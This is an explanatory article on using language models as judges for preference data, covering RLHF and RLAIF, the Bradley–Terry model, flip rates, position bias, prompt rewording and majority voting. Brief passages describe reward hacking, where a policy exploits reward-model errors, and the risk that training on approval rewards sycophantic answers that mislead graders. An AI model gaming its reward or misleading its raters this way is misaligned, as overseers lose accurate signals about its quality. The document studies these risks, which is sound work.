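# Using LLMs to Judge Preference Data: Self-Consistency, Faithful Reasoning and the Risk of Misleading Raters

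## What preference data are and what an LLM judge does

Preference data are records of comparisons between texts. Each record, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two answers and a label that marks one answer as better. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these pairs to rank models and train new ones. At first, all the labels came from raters, the people, usually paid, who compare or score answers. Since about 2023, LLMs have taken over much of this work, and a model that does it is called a judge. A judge's verdict is its choice between two answers or its score for one, and its rationale is the explanation it writes for that verdict.

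Developers need comparisons because nobody can write a formula for what makes an answer to an open question good. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, considers this one of the main reasons preference data work as well as they do.

### One pair on its way to a trained model

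Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*. The prompt gives the volume of a rectangular prism (96 cubic decimetres) and the area of its base (16 square decimetres) and asks for the height. One answer writes out the formula, substitutes the numbers and stops at h = 6. The other divides 96 by 16, gets 5, and ends with a full sentence giving the height as 5 decimetres. A rater who checks the arithmetic picks the first answer.

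Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such labels to change a model's behaviour. The team starts with a model that already follows instructions and samples several answers to each prompt. Raters compare the answers, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", though most teams then discard the strength of the preference. Next, the team trains a reward model, usually a language model with one small extra layer, that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. In the last step, the model under training (the policy) answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers instead of raters, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most teams also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point.

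To get from choices to numbers, most teams use the Bradley–Terry model, a classical statistical model of paired comparisons. If answer A has reward r_A and answer B has reward r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Rearranging the formula gives the gap that fits an observed preference: r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)). If raters choose A 55% of the time, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If they choose A 75% of the time, the gap is 1.10. In Ye and colleagues' illustration, the reward model gives the two prism answers 5 and 1, a gap of 4, which corresponds to a preference of about 98%.

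Training minimises −ln P(chosen answer preferred), averaged over all pairs. For a pair on which raters split 55 to 45, the average loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.20, since a wider gap would raise the loss on the 45 more than it would lower it on the 55. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and treats Bradley–Terry as only a local approximation to a complex feedback process. The gap is 0.20 whether every rater found the two answers nearly equal or two camps of raters held firm and opposite views, so the reward model loses that distinction.

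Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this pipeline but replaces the rater with a judge. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two versions at Google. Their judge was PaLM 2 Large, then a general-purpose Google model. Its prompt contained instructions, a text and two candidate answers, and ended with a cue for the preferred response. The researchers took the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text and rescaled them to add up to one. They ran every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results, because judges can show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer for its place in the prompt. This produced a soft label for each pair, such as 0.6 to 0.4. They trained the reward model on these labels and then trained the policy as before.

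A soft label of 0.6 from an LLM judge measures how strongly one model favours one response in a single pair, although it looks like a 60% share of raters. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing a human comparison probability with an AI proxy. The important questions are then how closely the proxy matches human judgement and how its bias later affects the policy.

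### Three ways of asking

The standard form of LLM judging goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Others had tried the idea at about the same time, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues were the first to study it systematically. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from creative writing to mathematics, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare six models' answers.

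Their best-known prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and choose between two answers. Accuracy is one of six considerations the model is told to weigh, along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. It then writes a short explanation and outputs a code for A, B or a tie. This format suits fine distinctions but gets expensive, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. Eight answers to one prompt make 28 pairs, or 56 calls to the judge if each pair runs in both orders.

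Scoring one answer at a time needs only eight calls. Zheng and colleagues warned that such scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. Training still often uses them. In a variant of RLAIF without a reward model, Lee and colleagues had the judge rate each new answer from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gives 7 and 8 equal probability, for example, the reward is 7.5. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mainly used scores from 0 to 9, because comparing all the answers in pairs would have taken far more computation.

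A rubric breaks the question into separate criteria. Lambert reprints one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. It has five hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and five looser principles, such as engaging language. Other rubrics give each item a weight and subtract points for common mistakes. Usually a language model also writes the rubrics, one for each prompt. A hard rule like "exactly five" leaves a judge little room for interpretation, but deciding whether language is engaging still takes the same kind of subjective judgment as assessing the whole response, on a narrower question.

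When a question has a right answer, the prompt can also include a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions, showing the two answers to each in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The count fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when the prompt contained a solution GPT-4 had written beforehand, without seeing the two answers. Twenty trials are few, but the drop is large. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, so the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it. For reasons like this, *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) defines a judge as a model together with a prompt template. Under this definition, a new template makes a different judge, whose reliability has to be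 measured again.

### Correctness, approval and reward

It is easy to confuse whether an answer is correct, whether a rater approves it, and how much reward it receives in training. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. Raters work under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that they may favor a confident answer even when it is wrong.

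The prism pair can show how the three differ. Suppose hurried raters chose the wrong answer 55 times out of 100 because it has the tidy closing sentence. The reward model that best fits their choices would score the wrong answer 0.20 higher than the right one. Reinforcement learning would then go beyond reproducing the 55 to 45 split, because it makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues used takes a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the spread of the scores. With only two answers in the group, a gap of 0.20 would push the policy exactly as hard as a gap of 4.

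Reward can drift from correctness even when raters are careful. The reward model is trained on a limited set of answers, and its scores for similar answers are mostly sensible, so early in training a rising reward tends to go with better answers. But the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers, and the reward model overrates some of them. The training algorithm cannot distinguish these from answers that score well because they are good, and the longer it optimizes for high scores, the more of these errors it exploits. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises without any gain in what it was meant to measure.

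Lambert cites an early demonstration from Anthropic, whose researchers in 2022 split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. This test can reveal errors specific to one reward model, but not mistakes the raters share, such as a liking for confident wrong answers, because both halves of the data would contain them.

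### Why judges took over from raters

The most obvious reason to use an LLM judge is cost. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a strong model costs less than one cent. At those prices, 100,000 labels would cost about $100,000 or more from human raters and under $1,000 from a judge. Judges are also faster. Data vendors typically deliver human labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers must book raters for mathematics or programming weeks ahead.

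Both advantages would matter little if judges chose differently from people, so the early agreement figures were important. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with raters, most of them graduate students, in 85% of cases, while raters agreed with each other in 81%. These figures exclude ties, and the team counted a case as a tie if GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. With ties included, the figures are 66% and 63%. Agreement between GPT-4 and raters rose from about 70% when the two models being compared performed similarly to nearly 100% when they were far apart. When raters disagreed with GPT-4, the team showed them its judgement. They found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%, which may mean that GPT-4 was right or only that it was persuasive.

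Lee and colleagues reported a similar result for summaries. Their judge matched the raters' choice 78% of the time, while an earlier estimate put agreement between raters at 73–77%. This comparison somewhat favors the judge, because the team had kept only pairs on which the rater was highly confident. Their stronger evidence comes from the trained policies. New raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to those of the model before reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the RLHF policy's 73% of the time, but the difference was not significant. When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. A year later, Wei and colleagues found only mediocre agreement between judges and raters, and large effects of the prompt template. In any case, agreement with raters measures whether a judge picks the responses people approve of, not whether those responses are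 correct, and raters do not always agree with their own earlier choices.

Judges nonetheless became routine in training. The September 2026 version of Lambert's book calls RLAIF a default method. Anthropic trains Claude with Constitutional AI, in which a model compares two answers against a written principle, and NVIDIA has combined raters' labels with model feedback for its Nemotron models. Developers can do without both human and AI labels where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. Liu and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that RLHF and RLAIF remain the predominant way to train models for other tasks. Leading laboratories still prize human data, and the exact balance of human and AI feedback in their newest models is not public.

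As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human labels as noisy with little bias, and LLM judges' labels as less noisy but more biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not remove bias. Human labels have little bias only by comparison, since his list of biases in human data includes a preference for long answers and for agreement.

Relying on a judge's labels therefore carries four risks. The judge may be inconsistent, giving different verdicts on the same pair or verdicts that contradict each other. Its rationale may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe what actually produced the verdict. The judge may be sycophantic, favoring agreement with the user over accuracy. Finally, training on approval may reward answers that mislead whoever grades them, a possibility that Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested on human raters.

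## Asking the judge the same question again

The most basic test of a judge is to show it the same pair again and see whether the verdict changes. A full check repeats this several times, changing one thing at a time to separate the sources of error.

| Step | What changes | What a new verdict points to |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the identical prompt | Nothing | Random variation in the model or the servers that run it |
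| Swap the two answers | Their order | Position bias |
| Reword the instructions | The wording, but not the question or the criteria | Sensitivity to the prompt |
| Change the judge | The model | Preferences peculiar to one model |

These steps test one pair at a time, so they cannot detect contradictions between pairs, such as the judge preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

The plain rerun comes first because the other steps need it as a baseline. If a judge changes its verdict on 8% of pairs when nothing has changed, and on 10% when a team rewords the instructions, the wording accounts for only about two of those ten points. The order of the answers also has to stay the same across reruns. If the team shuffles the answers each time, a judge that always picks the first one will seem to choose at random.

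The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (runs that give the most common verdict) / (all runs).

If a judge picks A in 40 runs out of 50, picks B in 7 and calls a tie in 3, its flip rate on that pair is 20%.

### Rerunning the identical prompt

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compare every pair of answers 50 times. The pairs covered 29 questions in ten categories, from coding and writing to ethics. GPT-4o-mini wrote answer A to every question and the larger GPT-4o wrote answer B, and Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good. The judges could choose A, B or a tie, and the order of the answers varied at random between runs. Each judge also scored every answer separately 50 times, from 1 to 10.

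The mean flip rate was 13.6%, and it was nearly the same for both judges (13.3% and 13.9%). Most questions had much lower rates, with a median of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. The verdict never changed on 11 questions for GPT-4o-mini and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini. However, each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 of the 29 questions (28%). Coding, writing and reasoning were the least stable categories, but with two to four questions in each category, the differences were not statistically significant.

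The highest flip rate was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning question. The judge's most common verdict on that question was a tie, in 22 of 50 runs, and it chose A or B in the other 28. Yagubyan calls this worse than a fair 50/50 split, but the rate could exceed 50% only because ties count as a third verdict, which raises the maximum from 50% to 67%.

The 13.6% flip rate probably overstates the random variation on ordinary data, because close pairs are the hardest to judge consistently and a typical dataset also contains many easy ones. Some of the flips may also be position bias, since the order was shuffled. But the figure understates how often two single runs would disagree, because it compares each run with the majority. An item that splits 80/20 has a flip rate of 20%, but two runs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The same calculation on Yagubyan's per-question results shows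 that two single runs would disagree on at least 18% of questions.

Much of this variation is by design, because a language model normally picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely candidate. When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons ten times at temperature zero, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still varied on 7 of the 29 questions, and on one its flip rate was 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's servers. If these runs also shuffled the order of the answers, position bias may explain some of it too, since a judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50%.

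*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) avoided that problem by keeping the order fixed. Four judges from Google and Anthropic compared the answers for each item ten times at temperature zero, and their verdicts still changed. The share of pairs of runs that disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are not directly comparable with Yagubyan's, because ten runs that split 8 to 2 count as 20% on Yagubyan's measure and 36% on Ayyagari's. One likely cause, which Ayyagari proposes but did not test, is rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the other requests a server is handling. When two verdicts are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in a sum can change which one the judge gives.

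This noise affects model rankings less than it affects individual verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts, yet the same models made up its top one, three and five in all ten reruns, because each model's score averages hundreds of verdicts. For the noisier Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs. Noise matters more in a preference dataset, because each verdict is kept as the label for a single pair.

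Scores also vary between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each on identical prompts. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the runs agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. By convention, 0.8 counts as good. On a yes-or-no question about whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On ratings from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen models were fairly steady for coherence and factual consistency but very unsteady for fluency. On comparisons from MT-Bench, even Qwen 3 reached only 0.56 and gave the same verdict in all three runs on just 61.3% of items.

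Haldar and Hockenmaier's results hardly support their conclusion that judges are less accurate when random sampling is switched off (temperature zero). On the yes-or-no task, Qwen 3's accuracy averaged 79.4% across runs with sampling and was 79.2% without, and for all three judges the loss was no larger than the normal spread between runs. Temperature zero is therefore a reasonable default for a single call, although it does not guarantee the same verdict next time.

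### Swapping the answers

To test for position bias, a team shows the judge every pair in both orders and checks whether it picks the same answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this with three smaller judges on 1,120 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs, a small Qwen 3 model on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%.

A judge can be almost perfectly consistent on reruns and still favor answers because of their position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero. They showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B had a rerun reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but it picked the same position in 69% of its comparisons. A judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score on reruns and be useless.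 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of an even split. GPT-5.4, released a month after Opus 4.6, was off by eight points, so a newer model isn't necessarily less biased. The researchers had switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, including GPT-5.4, and the figures may differ with it on.

Judges tend to be less consistent on harder questions. Swapping the two answers changed the verdict on a median of 9% of pairs in MT-Bench and 17% in JudgeBench, a benchmark whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, were more consistent on JudgeBench. Teams should therefore test the swap on a sample of their own data.

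The direction of the bias also differs between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose the summary shown second both times for 794 of these pairs, and the one shown first both times for only one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary, in 273 of 329 such pairs.

This result makes one of Yagubyan's findings look doubtful. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that GPT-4o-mini strongly favours the first position, because A won the majority on 21 of 29 questions (72%; the 59% for GPT-4.1-mini could be chance). But GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A, and the order varied between runs. If "A" in the results refers to the answer, the 72% may reflect a preference for the judge's own answers rather than for a position, a possible confound that Yagubyan acknowledges. If "A" refers to the first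 position, GPT-4o-mini must have picked whatever came first in all 50 runs on ten questions, and whatever came second in all 50 runs on another. The first reading seems more plausible. Recording the order of every run and reporting the results for each order separately would have settled the question.

Asking the judge how sure it is does not replace asking again with the order swapped. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges that compared search results. In about 75% of the cases where the two orders produced contradictory verdicts, the model's confidence was above 95% both times. Scoring answers one at a time does not remove order effects either, because a rubric has an order too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from a fixed rubric order with rankings from a balanced one. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study, the top-ranked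 answer changed in 21–38% of cases.

### Rewording the instructions

Yagubyan tried two versions of the judging prompt on ten questions, with 20 runs for each version and judge. The majority verdict changed between versions in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question (25%). Some of these changes would probably have happened without any rewording. If an item splits 55/45, two separate batches of eleven runs with the same prompt produce different majorities about 46% of the time. The two prompts also contained slightly different instructions. One included an instruction to weigh helpfulness, correctness and completeness, while the other had no criteria but included an instruction to think step by step.

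*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) addresses the first problem by showing judges each item four times, twice under each of two wordings. The researchers subtracted the agreement between identical prompts from the agreement between the two wordings. When Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, for example, it repeated its rating 99.8% of the time under the same wording and 79.2% under a new one, so rewording lowered its agreement by about 21 percentage points.

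Across the 25 judges, the average loss was 18 points for rating coherence, 6 for judging whether a statement is true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two chatbot answers and 3 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Much of the coherence loss came from the five-point scale, which has more neighbouring values a verdict can shift to. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five scores into "high" and "low", 59% of the loss disappeared. Wording therefore seems to matter less for preference pairs than for scores.

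The researchers point out that the subtraction can make a noisy judge look insensitive to wording. If a judge often disagrees with itself on identical prompts, its agreement can't fall much further when the wording changes. They therefore did not interpret results where agreement on identical prompts was below 90%.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects with five wordings per task. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Five identical runs at almost zero temperature scored 0.89, while agreement across the five wordings averaged between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on the task. Human raters given the same reworded instructions scored 0.80. The raters who checked the wordings gave them only 76 out of 100 for equivalence, so part of the drop may reflect real differences in meaning.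 Combining verdicts from several wordings made the results much steadier. A selective version of this gave 86% of the benefit with about twice the compute of a single prompt, compared with five times for all five wordings.

### Changing the judge

Yagubyan's two judges had the same majority verdict on 22 of 29 questions, or 76%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because both judges chose A more often than B. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

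κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Given how often each judge chose A, B or a tie, we would expect them to agree 51% of the time by chance. So κ = (0.76 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.51, which is conventionally considered moderate (it equals the chance agreement only by coincidence). In three of the seven disagreements, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner, so the judges may differ partly in how much better one response must be before they pick it.

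Correcting for chance can make a judge's agreement with humans look much less impressive. Norman and colleagues found that judges agreed with human labels on 79–85% of MT-Bench pairs, excluding those the humans had called ties, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51.

Results that hold in every rerun of one judge can fail with another. Ayyagari listed 15 expected orderings of models, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in every rerun of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held for every judge that evaluated them. Both of Yagubyan's judges came from OpenAI, so the study cannot show how much more two judges from different companies would have disagreed.

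### How many votes a verdict needs

The obvious remedy for random variation is to run the judge several times and take the majority. If each run gives a particular verdict with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that this verdict wins a majority of three is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.8 that is 0.512 + 0.384, or about 90%. The general formula for an odd number of votes k is

P = Σ C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k − j), summed from j = (k + 1)/2 to k,

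where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of k. For simplicity this leaves out ties.

| Share of runs that give the verdict | 1 run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% |

A majority vote over repeated runs quickly settles an item on which the judge's verdicts split 80/20. It helps very little when they split 55/45, because it would take around 270 runs for the majority to match the judge's usual verdict 95% of the time. Hardly any label justifies that many runs, especially since a 55/45 split suggests that the judge has almost no preference.

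Yagubyan's data follow the same pattern. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Average agreement rose to 90% with three runs and 95% with eleven. For questions with a mean flip rate below 10%, three runs were enough to reach 95%, but for the others even 50 were not. It therefore makes sense to run every pair three to five times and add more runs only for pairs with split verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends at least ten runs for every pair, which would waste most of them on pairs whose verdicts never change.

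The bottom row of the table shows the more worrying case, in which the judge usually picks the wrong answer. Suppose B is better, but something about A, such as its length or confident tone, leads the judge to choose A in 70% of runs. A single run is then right 30% of the time, and a majority vote over eleven runs is right only 8% of the time. Voting makes the judge's usual verdict more likely to be the final result, whether or not that verdict is right. Yagubyan blurs the distinction between consistency and correctness by counting the flips in a 100-question benchmark as 13.6 "incorrect" outcomes. The study measured how often the judge agreed with its own majority verdict and never checked which answers were better.

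*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows the effect in real data. GPT-OSS-120B checked coding work against individual rubric items, and on about a fifth of the items, most of its runs were wrong. On those items, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero was guaranteed because the study used the same nine runs to select the items, but the formula predicts the earlier decline.

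Current models have the same problem. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested judges on 23 pairs of AI systems where human voters clearly preferred one. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 25 verdicts reliably reproduced the human preference on 22 of the pairs, whereas human votes needed a sample of 50 or more on eight pairs. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, failed to reproduce the human preference on eight pairs at any sample size in the study, so collecting more labels from it would not have helped on those pairs.

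Position bias is the only bias that repeated runs can largely cancel. If half the runs show the answers in one order and half in the other, a preference for the first answer shown helps both equally. Teams have no similar way to reverse a preference for confident answers.

Using several different judges should help in principle, since each might make different mistakes. In practice they make many of the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human raters. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel carries as much information as

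k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single judge reached 71.8%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar figure for preference pairs, with ten open-weight judges worth about 3.5. Choosing judges from different model families did not remove the shared errors. A second judge is still worth having, mainly because its disagreements mark the pairs that need a closer look. Agreement between judges is much weaker evidence that a label is right.

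Running a judge twice on a small set of items with known answers can show in advance whether voting will help. Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time. If it has a 70% chance of being right on every item, both runs will be right on about 49% of items, and voting could bring its accuracy close to 100%. If it is always right on 70% of items and always wrong on the rest, both runs will be right on 70%, and voting will change nothing. Real judges fall somewhere in between, and *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) uses this kind of data to derive limits on how much voting can help.

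### When to record a tie

If votes stay close to even, or the verdict follows the order of the answers, a team has to decide how to label the pair. The usual rule is to count a verdict that changes with the order as a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this rule, and Zheng and colleagues applied it to GPT-4. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks a winner at random when the orders disagree, which is convenient in a tournament because one answer has to advance. In training data, random winners average out to a tie, but each pair gets a definite label that may be wrong. A soft label of 0.5 avoids this by training the reward model to score the two answers equally.

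A team that uses a voting rule should set its threshold before looking at the results. A judge with no preference would still split ten runs 8 to 2 or wider about 11% of the time. Requiring at least 9 to 1 cuts this to 2%, but a pair that truly splits 80/20 would then pass only 38% of the time, compared with 68% under the looser rule. The stricter threshold suits a small dataset, where each label matters more. With plenty of data, a few more false winners may be worth accepting to keep the weaker preferences.

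Scores are a weak check on whether a win is real. Yagubyan found that the two answers' mean scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet in direct comparisons both judges usually picked a winner, although the prompt allowed a tie. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can turn weak or nonexistent differences into apparent preferences. But the scores may understate the real differences, because the means were 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room at the top of the scale. Single scores are also too noisy to separate close answers, since they varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

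*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) provides evidence for the opposite view. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score out of 100, although one was better by the study's reference standard. When GPT-5 compared the same answers directly, it chose a winner in 97.9% of the pairs and reached 78.5% accuracy. Even where the real difference was small, it was right 66% of the time. Equal scores alone are therefore a poor reason to record a tie.

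A tie between contradictory verdicts shows only that this judge, with this prompt, could not separate the answers, not that they are equally good. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds the cause of a tie by making four calls per pair, with two prompt wordings in each of the two answer orders. The tie comes from position if the judge picks the first answer in all four calls, and from the wording if each wording favours a different answer in both orders. At temperature zero, 905 of one Qwen judge's 929 evenly split votes came from always choosing the first answer.

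*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) compares such ties with human judgement. A tie was correct when people had no clear preference either, but it discarded a real difference when people agreed on a winner. Before accepting many ties, a team can give a sample of them to human raters. If the raters mostly agree on a winner, the team needs a better judge or human labels for those pairs.

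## Checking that different verdicts fit together

A judge can give the same verdict every time it sees a given pair and still contradict itself from one verdict to another. It may score answer A above answer B, then prefer B when it sees the two side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C but prefer C to A, when transitivity requires it to prefer A to C. A team can check for both contradictions without human labels.

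### Scores against direct comparisons

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, give a precise definition of a conflict between scores and comparisons. Let S_x and S_y be the scores of two answers, and let C be 1 if the judge prefers x in a direct comparison, −1 if it prefers y and 0 if it calls a tie. The verdicts conflict if

- S_x > S_y and C ≤ 0,
- S_x < S_y and C ≥ 0, or
- S_x = S_y and C ≠ 0.

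The conflict ratio is the share of pairs that meet one of these conditions. It is strict, because a tie in one format and a winner in the other counts as a conflict. The researchers took questions from MT-Bench and from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from real users, and had judges score the answers from 1 to 5. The conflict ratio was 23.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o.

Some of these conflicts arise because whole-number scores discard information. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another answer a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. The expected scores are

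0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4 and 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1.

If the team keeps only the likeliest rating, both answers get a 4 and the difference disappears. When the judge then prefers the first answer in a direct comparison, the pair counts as a conflict, even though the judge's rating probabilities also favored the first answer. *TrustJudge* gives a real example of a rating split between two scores, in which the judge gave a travel post about Hawaii a 3 with 62% probability and a 4 with 38%, for an expected score of 3.38.

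Wang and colleagues propose keeping the judge's whole probability distribution over scores. The judge rates each answer on a 100-point scale, and the team converts the expected score back to a five-point scale. This cut the conflict ratio to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and 22.6% for GPT-4o. G-Eval, a 2023 method that also weights scores by probability, achieved most of that reduction, reaching 15.8% and 23.2% in the same test. Any method that breaks ties would also achieve some of it, because equal scores conflict with any comparison that has a winner. Even breaking ties at random would resolve about half of those conflicts.

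A judge's scores and its direct comparisons agree much less when the answers are similar. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* had 13 judges score every answer twice, then checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison. When six models of very different ability had written the answers, the best judge, GPT-5-Chat, was consistent on 77.7% of pairs. When a single model had written all six answers, its rate fell to 41.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 32.5%. Many of these failures are probably ties in the scores rather than reversals. Even so, validating a judge on comparisons doesn't show that its scores are reliable enough to train on.

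### Looking for cycles

Wang and colleagues count two kinds of transitivity violation among three answers. In a circular violation, the judge prefers x to y and y to z but does not prefer x to z. In a tie violation, it rates x equal to y and y equal to z but picks a winner between x and z. They count a verdict as a tie if it changes with the order of the answers.

Their headline figure is that 15.2% of five-answer sets had at least one transitivity violation for Llama 3.1 70B. Each set contains ten triples, so the share of triples with a violation may be as low as 2%. The rate also depends heavily on what judges are asked. For the same model, an average of 18.3% of triples broke transitivity when judges compared answers on factuality, coherence or helpfulness alone.

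Wang and colleagues repair the comparisons by adding up the judge's probabilities for each verdict across the two orders. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and a tie 0.1 when A comes first, and A 0.4, B 0.5 and a tie 0.1 when B comes first. The usual rule records a tie, because the most likely verdict changed from A to B. The sums are 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for a tie, so the repaired verdict is A. The table gives the results of both repairs.

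| Judge | Scores conflict with comparisons | Sets of five with a violation | Comparisons that match the reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of sets with a violation fell by more than two thirds, but the share of correct comparisons rose by only 1.2 points. Even that small rise may overstate the method's benefit. A tie counts as wrong whenever one answer is better, so replacing ties with winners makes some comparisons correct by chance.

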